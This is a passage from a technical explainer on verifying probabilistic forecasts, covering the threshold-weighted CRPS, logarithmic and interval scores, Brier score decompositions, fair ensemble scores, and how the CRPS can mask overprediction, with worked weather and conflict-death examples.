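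### Units and wide ranges

A Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and an outcome coded as 0 or 1, so it has no unit. Its value is the same whether the threshold is written as 35 °C or 95 °F. Integrating the Brier score over all temperature thresholds gives the CRPS, which has the unit of the forecast variable, so a CRPS of 0.66 °C is equivalent to 1.19 °F.

The integral also gives every degree, millimetre or death the same weight, so a small error in probability over a wide range can outweigh a large one over a narrow range. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 to exceeding each threshold from 0 to 24 deaths in a country, and 0.1 to exceeding each threshold from 25 to 999, and then no one dies. The 25 lower thresholds each have a Brier score of 0.25, for a total of 6.25 deaths. The 975 higher thresholds each have a Brier score of only 0.01, but together they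 add 9.75.

For weather, the more common problem is that ordinary amounts contribute so much to the CRPS that they obscure how well a model forecasts extreme ones. In *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, Loveday and Hertneky (2025) compared six-hour rainfall forecasts from HRRR, a physics-based model with a 3 km grid, and GraphCast-GFS, an AI model with a much coarser grid, at weather stations across the contiguous United States over 32 months. They turned each model's output into a distribution by treating the values at grid points around a station as an ensemble. Their plot of the average Brier score at each threshold showed that low thresholds contributed most of the CRPS, because light rain is far more common than heavy rain. When the two ensembles covered similar areas, HRRR had the better CRPS at all lead times, but above each station's 99th percentile of rainfall it was better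 only at short lead times.

### Weighting the thresholds

To get that second result, Loveday and Hertneky used the threshold-weighted CRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan proposed in its current form in 2011:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The nonnegative weight w(z) sets how much each threshold counts. A weight of 1 everywhere gives the ordinary CRPS. A weight of 1 above 35 °C and 0 below it includes only the Brier scores for thresholds above 35 °C. Putting all the weight on 35 °C gives the Brier score at that threshold.

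The table gives expected scores in the running example.

| Forecast | Brier score at 35 °C | twCRPS above 35 °C | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.134 | 0.152 °C | 1.13 °C |
| Anna (mean 34 °C, SD 1 °C) | 0.134 | 0.155 °C | 1.40 °C |
| Ben (mean 33 °C, SD 4 °C) | 0.156 | 0.225 °C | 1.31 °C |

The Brier score at 35 °C does not measure Anna's underprediction of much higher temperatures, and the weighted score penalizes it only slightly. Most of her errors are below 35 °C. Only the full CRPS includes those errors, and she scores worse than Ben on it.

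Evaluators can transform the forecasts and the observation and compute the ordinary CRPS instead of calculating the integral. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022) showed in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* that the two are equal. For a weight of 1 above a threshold t and 0 below it, the transformation replaces every value x with max(x, t), which is called clipping. In the five-member ensemble, clipping at 35 °C turns 31, 32, 33, 36 and 37 into 35, 35, 35, 36 and 37, and the observation of 34 becomes 35. The average distance to the observation is then 0.6 °C and the spread term is 0.4 °C, so the weighted score is 0.2 °C. Integrating the Brier scores gives the same result. Between 35 and 36 °C, two of the five members exceed the threshold and the observation does not, so the Brier score is 0.4² = 0.16. Between 36 and 37 °C, only one member exceeds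 it, so the Brier score is 0.2² = 0.04. Each interval is 1 °C wide, so the integral is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2 °C.

Clipping discards the differences between values below the threshold but keeps the fact that they were below it. If a day stayed at 20 °C, the score still penalizes a forecast that gave a high chance of passing 35 °C.

Other weights correspond to other transformations. Adding 1 to the forecasts and the observation, so that zero has a logarithm, and then taking logarithms gives each threshold z a weight of 1/(1 + z). In the example of the country without deaths, the lower thresholds then contribute 0.81 and the higher ones 0.04, so errors about small numbers of deaths now dominate the score.

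If the weight jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, the score cannot distinguish forecasts that differ only below it. Lerch and colleagues suggest weights that rise smoothly instead. In their simulation of the forecaster's dilemma, the abrupt weight gave the perfect forecast and the long-run distribution nearly the same score. A smooth weight centred on the same threshold gave the perfect forecast 0.053 and the long-run distribution 0.062.

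### Why the weight must not depend on the outcome

The weighted score stays proper because the evaluator sets the weight w(z) for each threshold before seeing the outcome. Multiplying a Brier score by a fixed weight does not change which probability gets the best expected score, so the true probability remains the best report at each threshold, and the true distribution remains the best report overall. The weight can also differ between places if it is set before the outcome is seen. Loveday and Hertneky gave each station its own threshold, calculated from the climate of 1990–2020.

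A weight that depends on the observed amount breaks the argument, because it multiplies the two possible outcomes by different numbers. Suppose an evaluator multiplies the Brier score by a when the event occurs and by b when it does not. If the true probability is π, the expected score is

aπ(1 − p)² + b(1 − π)p²

and the forecaster does best by reporting

p = aπ / (aπ + b(1 − π))

This equals π only if a = b, or if the event is certain or impossible. In the running example, giving hot days twice the weight of other days raises the best report from 0.159 to 0.274. Setting b to zero raises it to 1, the extreme case of the forecaster's dilemma.

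Allen and colleagues describe how Holzmann and Klar repair a weight that depends on the outcome by also applying it to the forecast. When the temperature passes 35 °C, their score compares it with the part of the predicted distribution above 35 °C, rescaled to add up to 1. On other days the score is zero. This score is proper, but it evaluates only the forecast of how far the temperature will rise once it passes the threshold. A forecaster can give any exceedance probability above zero without affecting the score, and the score is undefined if no ensemble member passes the threshold. To account for the missing probability, Holzmann and Klar add a score for the yes-or-no event, such as the Brier score.

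### The logarithmic score

Evaluators also use continuous scores that do not come from the Brier score. The logarithmic score for a distribution, which meteorologists call the ignorance score, is

LogS(F, y) = −log f(y)

where f is the density of the forecast, the height of its probability curve. It rewards a forecaster for putting a lot of probability very close to the observed value. For a normal forecast, Gneiting writes it as

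½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

where π is the number 3.14…. The first part rewards a narrow distribution, and the second penalizes distance from the mean, more severely the narrower the distribution is. In the running example with 34 °C observed, the score is 1.61 + 0.125 = 1.74. Measuring in Fahrenheit would add 0.59 to every forecast's score without changing the ranking.

The logarithmic score is strictly proper, but it cannot be an integral of Brier scores because it depends only on the forecast density at the observed value. Suppose a forecaster takes all the probability below 32 °C in the running example, 0.309, and moves it ten degrees lower. Neither the density at 34 °C nor the logarithmic score changes. But the probability of staying below each threshold between 22 and 32 °C increases, and the CRPS rises from 0.66 to 1.61 °C. A shift like this changes any integral of Brier scores that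 gives the affected thresholds positive weight.

Replacing the Brier score in the integral with the logarithmic score for yes-or-no events gives the continuous ranked logarithmic score, which is also proper. Like the continuous ranked probability score, it depends on the whole forecast distribution, so it differs from the logarithmic score for densities.

Statisticians disagree about whether a score should ignore the forecast distribution away from the true value. Gneiting and Raftery quote Bernardo, who argued in 1979 that only the probability near the true value should matter, and note that atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that give credit for being close. Bernardo also proved that, under some technical conditions, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper score that uses just the probability near the true value. Scoring by the density itself, without the logarithm,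 is improper.

The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence much more heavily than the CRPS does. Anna's distribution is too narrow, and its expected score is worse than the true distribution's by 0.27 °C on the CRPS and 1.31 on the logarithmic score. Ben's is too wide, and the differences are 0.18 °C and 0.32. Gneiting and Raftery found the same tendency in 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the North American Pacific Northwest. The five-member ensemble had too little spread, so they looked for the constant factor by which to multiply its standard deviation to get the best score. The best factor under the CRPS was 1.62, close to the 1.55 suggested by comparing the size of the errors with the spread. Under the logarithmic score it was 2.41, because the members' forecasts were occasionally almost identical and wrong, and only a large factor reduced the penalty for those cases.

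This sensitivity has advantages. Lerch and colleagues simulated observations from a normal distribution and measured how often a significance test could distinguish that distribution from one with heavier tails. For thresholds far out in the tail, the test was much more powerful when it used the ordinary logarithmic score than when it used scores weighted towards the tail. The difference in logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no test can be more powerful than one based on that ratio.

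The logarithmic score is awkward to use when a forecast has no density. Rain forecasts often give a positive probability to exactly zero, and an ensemble is only a list of values. An evaluator can fit a smooth curve to the ensemble, but Jordan and colleagues warn that the score may then depend heavily on the amount of smoothing when the observation falls in the tail. If observations are rounded, a forecaster can exploit the score by putting tall, thin spikes of density on the possible rounded values. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened in a forecasting competition in 2005. The CRPS avoids these difficulties because it uses cumulative probabilities.

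### The interval score

Some forecasters publish only a range, such as a 90% prediction interval. The interval score grades a central interval from l to u that should contain the observation with probability 1 − α:

IS(l, u; y) = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y < l, or + (2/α)(y − u) if y > u

If the observation falls inside the interval, the score is the interval's width. In the running example, the 90% interval runs from 29.7 to 36.3 °C and α is 0.1. An observation of 34 °C gives a score of 6.6 °C. An observation of 37 °C lies 0.71 °C above the interval, and the penalty of 20 times that distance raises the score to 20.8 °C.

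The factor 2/α makes the score proper. Raising the upper end u by a small amount always adds that amount to the width, and it reduces the penalty by 2/α times that amount whenever the observation lies above the interval. The increase and the expected reduction balance when the probability of an observation above u is α/2, so forecasters get the best expected score by placing u where they believe that probability is α/2. The same reasoning fixes the lower end.

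Judging intervals only by their width and how often they contain the observation can favor a bad method. Gneiting and Raftery compared three ways of making 95% intervals for a simulated series whose uncertainty changed from one step to the next. All three contained the observation about 95% of the time. The narrowest intervals had an average width of 3.79, against 4.00 for intervals from the true distribution, because they shrank to a single point when the uncertainty was greatest. Their interval score was worse, at 10.64 against 9.55 for the true intervals.

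A single interval score is not an integral of Brier scores over thresholds, because it uses only the two ends of the interval. Two forecasts with the same ends get the same score even if they spread the probability between them quite differently, which would change the Brier scores at thresholds inside the interval. The Brier score fixes a value and asks for its probability, while the interval score fixes two probabilities and asks for the values. Allen and colleagues note that the CRPS is also an integral over all the probability levels of a forecast. In terms of intervals, this means that

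CRPS = ∫ (α/2) IS_α dα, for α from 0 to 1

where IS_α is the score of the central interval with coverage 1 − α. Scoring every central interval of a forecast in this way gives the same total as scoring its exceedance probability at every threshold.

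## Splitting the Brier score to see the direction and source of error

A Brier score does not show whether the forecast probabilities were too high or too low. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.2 of passing a threshold on 100 days and 0.6 on another 100. The amount passes the threshold on 10 days in the first group and 50 in the second, so both probabilities were 0.1 too high. The Brier score is

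(10 × 0.8² + 90 × 0.2² + 50 × 0.4² + 50 × 0.6²) / 200 = 0.18

A second forecaster who gave 0 and 0.4 on the same days would have been 0.1 too low every time, but her score would also be 0.18. To tell the two forecasters apart, an evaluator can compare the forecast probabilities with the observed frequencies, calculate the loss separately for exceedances and for other days, or compare the sum of the forecast probabilities with the number of exceedances.

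### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms by grouping the cases according to the forecast probability. Suppose the forecaster gave the probability Pₖ on nₖ of N occasions, and the event occurred in a share fₖ of them. With b as the base rate over all occasions,

BS = (1/N) Σₖ nₖ(Pₖ − fₖ)² − (1/N) Σₖ nₖ(fₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

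The first term, reliability, measures how far the forecast probabilities are from the observed frequencies, so despite its name a low value is good. The second, resolution, measures how much the observed frequencies in the groups differ from the base rate, and a high value is good. The third, uncertainty, depends only on how common the event was.

The split follows from the algebra that proved the Brier score proper. Within a group the forecast is constant, so the average score is (Pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ). In the example this is 0.01 + 0.09 for the first group and 0.01 + 0.25 for the second. The average of 0.09 and 0.25 is 0.17. The base rate is 60/200 = 0.3, which gives an uncertainty of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The difference between 0.21 and 0.17 is 0.04, the average squared distance between the groups' frequencies and the base rate. The full split is therefore

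0.18 = 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.21

Siegert (2017), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, showed that each term also compares the scores of simple forecasts. Replacing the forecasts of 0.2 and 0.6 with the observed frequencies, 0.1 and 0.5, would have lowered the score from 0.18 to 0.17, and this reduction of 0.01 is the reliability term. Forecasting the base rate every day would have scored 0.21, and the resolution term is the 0.04 difference between that score and the corrected forecasts' 0.17.

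This form of the split works for any score, including the CRPS, and lets the evaluator choose a harder reference than the base rate. Siegert applied it to forecasts of European summer temperatures, which had a clear trend. The CRPS resolution was 0.079 °C against the long-run distribution, but only 0.043 °C against a forecast based on the previous summer.

A reliability diagram shows the direction of the errors. It plots observed frequency against forecast probability, and calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. The first forecaster's points, (0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.5), lie below the diagonal, so this forecaster overpredicts. The second forecaster's points, (0, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5), lie above it. The reliability term is 0.01 for both because it squares the vertical distances from the diagonal.

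### How the grouping changes the terms

Murphy's three terms add up exactly to the Brier score if all the forecasts in each group have the same value. Probabilities computed from a predicted distribution rarely repeat, so evaluators usually sort them into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) showed that the sum can then differ from the Brier score, because the calculation replaces each forecast with the average of its bin.

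Putting all 200 forecasts of the example into one bin shows the problem. The average forecast is 0.4 and the event frequency is 0.3, so reliability is 0.01, resolution is 0 and uncertainty is 0.21. Together these give 0.22, but the Brier score is 0.18. Two more terms make up the difference: the variance of the forecasts within the bin, which adds 0.04, and twice their covariance with the outcomes, which subtracts 0.08. Stephenson and colleagues suggest counting both as part of the resolution, which here restores it to 0.04. In their example, forecasts of sea surface temperature in the equatorial Pacific, the three-term sum exceeded the true Brier score by up to 25% when they used few bins.

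Very narrow bins cause a different error. With one forecast in each bin, the observed frequency is always 0 or 1, so the corrected forecasts look perfect and the whole Brier score counts as poor reliability. Chance also raises the reliability term in larger groups, but by less. If 0.2 and 0.6 had been the true probabilities and the days were independent, the term would average 0.002 with 100 days in each group and 0.02 with ten. The observed value of 0.01 is therefore good evidence of miscalibration with 100 days in each group, but would be no evidence of it with ten.

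Ferro and Fricker (2012) found that the standard split generally overestimates the reliability term and underestimates the uncertainty term, compared with their values in a very large sample. It can either overestimate or underestimate the resolution term. They also proved that no split can be free of such bias.

The choice of bins affects the diagram too. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and got three drastically different diagrams.

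### Recalibration by isotonic regression

Dimitriadis and colleagues derive the bins from the data, assuming only that the event does not become less frequent as the forecast probability rises. They then use isotonic regression to find the non-decreasing recalibrated probabilities that best fit the outcomes.

The calculation uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and starts with a separate group for each value. Wherever a group has a higher event frequency than the next one, the algorithm merges the two and recalculates the frequency. It repeats this until the frequencies no longer decrease from one group to the next. The table shows the steps for six forecasts.

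| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the first merger | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recalibrated probability | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

In the new decomposition, miscalibration is the score of the original forecasts minus the score of the recalibrated ones. Discrimination is the score of a constant base-rate forecast minus the score of the recalibrated forecasts. Uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecast, as before. For the Brier score and every other proper score, miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty exactly equals the score of the original forecasts, and neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative.

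In the 200-day example the frequencies already rise from 0.1 to 0.5, so the algorithm merges nothing and the terms equal Murphy's. The two sets of terms differ if the forecaster ranks the days wrongly. Suppose the event had occurred on 50 of the days given 0.2 and on 10 of the days given 0.6. Murphy's resolution would still be 0.04, because the frequencies would be just as far from the base rate. Isotonic regression would merge the two groups at 0.3, and discrimination would be zero.

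At Niamey, the split showed that forecasts with a poor score still contained useful information. ECMWF's raw ensemble had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant base rate. But it discriminated better than a statistically corrected version of the same ensemble, at 0.044 against 0.030. The corrected version scored better overall, at 0.232, because its miscalibration was 0.018, against 0.066 for the raw ensemble. Much of the raw ensemble's miscalibration was overprediction. When it gave rain a probability between 17% and 38%, rain fell on 12.5% of those days.

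The same terms can show that a ranking depends on calibration. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers: The triptych* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares above a given strength. The Korean space weather agency's forecasts had a better Brier score than those from Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193). The Dublin forecasts overpredicted flares and had higher miscalibration (0.034 against 0.007), but they also had higher discrimination (0.052 against 0.035). Recalibrating both would have reversed the ranking, with scores of about 0.16 for Dublin and 0.18 for Korea.

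The correction is fitted to the same outcomes it is scored on, so such recalibrated scores overstate future performance, as Bröcker (2012) warned in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*. In the six-forecast table, the correction assigns probabilities of 0 and 1 based on one or two cases. According to *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023), using the same outcomes is acceptable for diagnosing past forecasts, but a correction intended for use must be tested on separate data.

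The uncertainty term also helps when comparing scores across thresholds. Gross and Möller (2024), in *The zero degree of freedom non-central chi squared distribution for ensemble postprocessing*, forecast daily rainfall at 12 German weather stations. For their new method, the terms give a Brier score of 0.069 for more than 5 mm and 0.0067 for more than 30 mm. The score is about ten times lower at 30 mm because heavy rain is rare, which reduces the uncertainty from 0.133 to 0.0086. As a share of uncertainty, discrimination fell from 49% to 31% and miscalibration rose from 1% to 9%. Only 76 cases passed 30 mm, so chance may account for some of the rise in miscalibration.

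### Loss on exceedances and on non-exceedances

An evaluator can also split the score by outcome. In the 200-day example, the 60 exceedances contribute

(10 × 0.8² + 50 × 0.4²) / 200 = 0.072

and the 140 non-exceedances contribute

(90 × 0.2² + 50 × 0.6²) / 200 = 0.108

Both parts are divided by all 200 cases, as in *Beyond the record*, so they add up to the Brier score.

Raising a probability lowers the loss if the event occurs and increases it if the event does not. Calibrated forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 would have given a loss of 0.103 on the exceedances and 0.067 on the non-exceedances. The extra 0.1 of probability reduced the loss on exceedances by 0.031 but increased the loss on non-exceedances by 0.041, for a net increase of 0.01.

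If the true probability of an exceedance is π, raising the forecast p by a small amount δ reduces the expected loss on exceedances by about 2π(1 − p)δ and increases the expected loss on non-exceedances by about 2(1 − π)pδ. The two changes are equal when p = π. Above that point, raising p further increases the total expected loss.

Even a forecaster who gives the true probability π has some loss on non-exceedances, so a large loss there does not prove overprediction. This forecaster's expected loss is π(1 − π)² from exceedances and (1 − π)π² from non-exceedances, so non-exceedances account for a share π of the total. For a rare event that share should be very small, so a large share may indicate overprediction.

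Ben's forecast of passing 37 °C in the running example shows how large the effect can be.

| Forecast of passing 37 °C | Expected loss on exceedances | Expected loss on non-exceedances | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability (0.023) | 0.0217 | 0.0005 | 0.022 |
| Ben (0.159) | 0.0161 | 0.0246 | 0.041 |

Ben's Brier score is about a quarter lower than the ideal forecaster's on days above 37 °C, but nearly fifty times as high on the other days.

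Neither part is a proper score by itself, for the same reason that scoring only the exceedances creates the forecaster's dilemma. The parts can show why one forecaster has a better Brier score than another, but only their sum ranks the forecasters fairly.

### The occurrence ratio

The occurrence ratio Q gives the direction of the total error. The probabilities in the 200-day example add up to 100 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.6 = 80, and 60 exceedances occurred, so Q is 80/60 = 1.33. If the forecasts had been calibrated and the days independent, the number of exceedances would have averaged 80 with a standard deviation of about 6, so the shortfall of 20 is unlikely to be chance.

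The table compares five pairs of probabilities for the same 200 days. In two of the pairs, the errors cancel in the total. Resolution is 0.04 for every pair.

| Probabilities for the two groups | Brier score | Reliability | Loss on exceedances | Loss on non-exceedances | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.072 | 0.108 | 1.33 |
| 0 and 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.140 | 0.040 | 0.67 |
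| 0 and 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.122 | 0.058 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 and 0.5 (calibrated) | 0.17 | 0 | 0.103 | 0.067 | 1.00 |

A forecaster who gives 0 and 0.6 exaggerates the difference between the two groups, and one who gives 0.2 and 0.4 understates it. Both have a Q of exactly 1, even though every probability was off by 0.1. The reliability term shows these errors but not their direction, so an evaluator needs both that term and Q, and preferably the diagram as well.

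The reliability term equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors across cases. The average error is b(Q − 1), so overall overprediction adds b²(Q − 1)² to the Brier score. In the first row this is 0.3² × 0.33² = 0.01, which is the entire reliability term. In the third and fourth rows it is zero, and the reliability term comes entirely from variation between the groups.

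For rare events, this contribution can be tiny even when Q is large. If an event has a base rate of 0.001 and the forecasts predict it eight times too often, the average error adds 0.00005 to the Brier score, about 5% of the uncertainty term. The reliability term will be larger if the excess probability is concentrated in a few cases. An evaluator who looked only at the Brier score could easily miss an eightfold error that is obvious from Q.

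### Small ensembles and the fair Brier score

The random variation in ensemble counts, which worsens the Brier score, also distorts these diagnostics. Suppose the true probability of exceeding 35 °C is the same every day, and a 50-member ensemble draws its members from the correct distribution. Days with a count of 11 then exceed 35 °C no more often than days with a count of 5, so the ensemble looks overconfident in a reliability diagram. The noise raises the reliability term but does not change Q on average, because high and low counts balance out.

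The noise also means that an ensemble can score better by underpredicting rare events. *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (Ferro, 2014) illustrates this with a one-member ensemble and an event that has a probability of 0.25. If the member is drawn from the correct distribution, it predicts the event a quarter of the time and has an expected Brier score of 0.375. A member that never predicts the event has a better expected score of 0.25.

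With M members drawn at a probability p, the expected score is

(p − π)² + π(1 − π) + p(1 − p)/M

For events with a probability of at most one half, this is lowest at

p = (2Mπ − 1) / (2(M − 1))

or at zero if that value is negative. For Ferro's event the best p is 0 with two members, 0.17 with four and 0.21 with eight. In the running example, a 50-member ensemble would get its best expected score at 37 °C by drawing exceedances with a probability of 0.013 instead of the true 0.023. Ferro (2017), in *Ensemble verification and extreme events*, pointed out that for an event with a probability of 1%, the best 50-member ensemble never shows it at all.

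A fair score removes this incentive. Ferro calls a score fair if an ensemble gets the best expected result when its members come from the same distribution as the observation. The fair Brier score is

(p − o)² − p(1 − p)/(M − 1)

where p is now the share of members above the threshold and o is the outcome. The divisor is M − 1 because the shares in a random sample give an average p(1 − p) that is too small by a factor of (M − 1)/M. Dividing by M − 1 compensates for this, and the subtraction then cancels the noise on average.

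Suppose 4 of 50 members exceed the threshold and the event does not occur. The share is 0.08, and the ordinary Brier score is 0.08² = 0.0064. Subtracting the correction, 0.08 × 0.92/49 = 0.0015, gives a fair score of 0.0049.

If the event does not occur, an ensemble with one member above the threshold gets a fair score of zero, the same as an ensemble with none. Ferro showed that every fair score for yes-or-no events must be the same in these two cases. Otherwise, when an event is very unlikely, an ensemble could improve its expected score by never having a member above the threshold.

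The fair score estimates the score an infinitely large ensemble from the same distribution would get, so evaluators can use it to compare ensembles of different sizes. The correction is often small. For two sets of seasonal rain forecasts, Ferro reports that it lowered the Brier scores by about 5% and usually didn't change their order.

All this assumes that the members are independent draws from one distribution, although the Brier score only requires that they be uncorrelated in whether they pass the threshold. If each pair of the M members has a correlation c, the correction has to be 1 + cM/(1 − c) times as large. With 50 members, a correlation of only 0.1 makes it 6.6 times as large. An evaluator cannot estimate c from the same ensemble and keep the score fair, and no single score is fair for every kind of dependence. Ferro considers independence a good approximation for many weather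 ensembles, because the chaotic atmosphere makes the simulations drift apart. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) warns that the fair CRPS also stops being fair for an ensemble of limited size when its members are not independent draws from one distribution.

Some evaluators keep the ordinary score on purpose. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced a machine-learning weather model, uses it because the aim is to score the probabilities from an ensemble of a specific size. The scoringrules library also uses the ordinary score by default, and its page on *Ensemble forecasts* explains that people have to make decisions from the members they have, without knowing the underlying distribution. The ordinary score therefore suits a user who will act on the share of members above a threshold, while a developer comparing the underlying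 distributions of two systems is better off with the fair score.

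## When a threshold score shows overprediction that a continuous score hides

A forecaster can have a better CRPS than another and still be the one who badly overpredicts how often a threshold will be passed. In the running example, Ben has a better expected CRPS than Anna, although his probability of passing 35 °C is nearly double the true probability and hers is exactly right.

### How a continuous score absorbs the error

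The CRPS adds up the Brier scores at every threshold, so the difference between two systems, A and B, is the sum of their differences at each one:

CRPS_B − CRPS_A = ∫ (BS_B(z) − BS_A(z)) dz

B can be worse over a range of high thresholds and still have the better total if it gains enough at other thresholds. Ben gains at ordinary temperatures, where Anna's forecasts are a degree too warm. His expected Brier scores add up to about 0.15 °C less than hers at thresholds below 35 °C, and to only 0.07 °C more at thresholds above it.

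The CRPS penalty for overprediction depends on how far the extra probability reaches. If a forecast gives probability p to m deaths and the rest to zero deaths, and nobody dies, it is off by p at each of the m thresholds from one death to m deaths. The CRPS sums the squared errors, so it is p²m, while the Brier score at any one of those thresholds is p². *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025), which describes a competition in forecasting conflict deaths, gives an example with a 10% chance of 101 deaths. If nobody dies, the CRPS is 0.1² × 101 = 1.01 deaths. The Brier score for at least 25 deaths would be 0.01.

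These two penalties have different units, so their effect depends on the size of the other errors in each average. The Brier score of a single case never exceeds 1, but the CRPS has no upper limit, and an error of one death is small compared with the errors that forecasters make about wars. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which introduces a model for forecasting conflict-related deaths, reports that 77 countries, or 40%, had at least one such death between August 2024 and July 2025, and that Ukraine had 57,166. Suppose a system forecasts each country's total for that year, and a revision moves its forecast for Ukraine 572 deaths (1% of the total) closer to the true number but also gives each of the 115 or so countries without deaths a 10% chance of 30 deaths. Those added chances would increase the sum of the CRPS values by only about 35 deaths, so the average would still improve a great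 deal. The Brier score for at least 25 deaths would get worse, because the added chances increase it and the change for Ukraine doesn't offset them, since the system already forecast that Ukraine would pass that threshold.

The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let b be the share of cases with large outcomes, which the system forecasts as single numbers. A revision reduces the error in each of those cases by e, and in every other case it adds a probability p of m deaths, although nobody dies there. The CRPS improves if

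b·e > (1 − b)·p²·m

If the system was already certain that the large outcomes would pass the threshold, and m passes it too, the Brier score worsens by (1 − b)p², however large e is. An occurrence ratio that was 1 before the revision rises to

Q = 1 + (1 − b)p/b

Q grows in proportion to p, while the penalty on either score grows with p². A small p can therefore add many forecast exceedances with little penalty.

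### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose nobody dies in 990 of 1,000 cases and 400 people die in each of the other ten. System A forecasts exactly 0 deaths in the quiet cases and 300 in the violent ones. System B gives each quiet case a 10% chance of 30 deaths and forecasts 350 in the violent ones.

A's forecasts for the quiet cases are perfect, and it misses by 100 deaths in each violent case:

CRPS_A = (990 × 0 + 10 × 100) / 1,000 = 1.000

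B pays 0.1² × 30 = 0.3 in each quiet case and misses by 50 in each violent one:

CRPS_B = (990 × 0.3 + 10 × 50) / 1,000 = 0.797

B's CRPS is about 20% better than A's. On the Brier score for at least 25 deaths, A scores a perfect 0, because it gave a probability of 0 to every quiet case and 1 to every violent one. B gave 0.1 to each of the 990 quiet cases and 1 to each of the 10 violent ones, so it scores 990 × 0.1² / 1,000 = 0.0099. B's probabilities add up to 109 exceedances, 99 of them in the quiet cases, but only 10 occurred, so its occurrence ratio is 10.9.

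The table shows where the difference in CRPS comes from.

| Thresholds (at least this many deaths) | A's Brier score at each | B's Brier score at each | Effect on B's CRPS compared with A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 | 0 | 0.0099 | +0.297 |
| 31 to 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 301 to 350 | 0.0100 | 0 | −0.500 |
| 351 to 400 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0 |

B scores better because of the 50 thresholds from 301 to 350 deaths, which only the ten violent cases passed. B may well be the better system for someone supplying field hospitals in those ten places. But someone who sends a team wherever B's forecast chance of at least 25 deaths is 10% or higher would send 1,000 teams, 990 of them unnecessarily.

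B ranks the cases perfectly, and recalibrating its 10% forecasts to zero would bring its Brier score to zero. Without that correction, its Brier skill score is zero, because its Brier score equals that of a constant forecast of the base rate, 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.

The reversal occurs only when outcomes are large. If 40 people had died in each violent case, with A forecasting 30 and B forecasting 35, the CRPS would have been 0.100 for A and 0.347 for B. The Brier scores for at least 25 deaths would not have changed.

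Restricting the CRPS to high thresholds hides B's overprediction even more. A threshold-weighted CRPS that counts only thresholds of 25 deaths or more gives 1.000 for A and 0.559 for B, because it drops most of the range in which B overpredicts and keeps all of the range in which B does better than A. Computing the CRPS on the logarithm of deaths plus one has the opposite effect, giving 0.003 for A and 0.035 for B, because the step from 0 to 30 deaths is far longer on that scale than the step from 300 to 350.

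### Rare events and small errors

The Brier score can itself be a weak test. B's excess probability of 0.1 is large, and smaller errors spread evenly over many cases hardly change the score when the event is rare. Suppose the event has the same true probability π in every case and a forecaster always reports Qπ. The expected score is then higher than the best possible one, π(1 − π), by (Qπ − π)². As a fraction, the increase is

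(Q − 1)²π / (1 − π)

| Occurrence ratio Q | π = 0.003 | π = 0.03 | π = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 3.1% | 11% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 3.1% | 11% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 49% | 178% |
| 10 | 24% | 251% | 900% |

At π = 0.003, forecasting twice as many events as occur raises the Brier score by 0.3%, and so does always forecasting a probability of zero (Q = 0). The CRPS is no more sensitive if the event always consists of exactly 30 deaths and nobody dies otherwise, because the expected CRPS is then 30 times the expected Brier score for any of these forecasts and rises by the same 0.3%.

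A little discrimination between cases can offset the Brier score penalty for a twofold overprediction. For example, a forecaster might know that the event is impossible in half the cases and has a probability of 0.006 in the other half, but add 0.003 to every forecast. The forecasts then predict twice as many events as occur, and their expected Brier score is the same as that of always forecasting the base rate.

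Overprediction is easier to see in the Brier score when it is concentrated in a few cases. In 1,000 cases with π = 0.003, overprediction by a factor of two raises the forecast total from three events to six. Spreading the three extra events evenly over all 1,000 cases raises the score by 0.3%. Adding 0.03 to the forecast probability in each of 100 cases raises it by 3%, and adding 0.3 in each of ten cases raises it by 30%.

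An evaluator can detect even a difference of 0.3 percentage points by comparing two sets of forecasts on the same cases. If an event has a probability of 0.003, and one forecaster always reports 0.003 while another always reports 0.006, the expected difference between their Brier scores reaches two standard errors after about 5,300 independent cases. Over that many cases, the event will occur about 16 times, while the second forecaster's probabilities imply about 32 occurrences.

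### The VIEWS challenge

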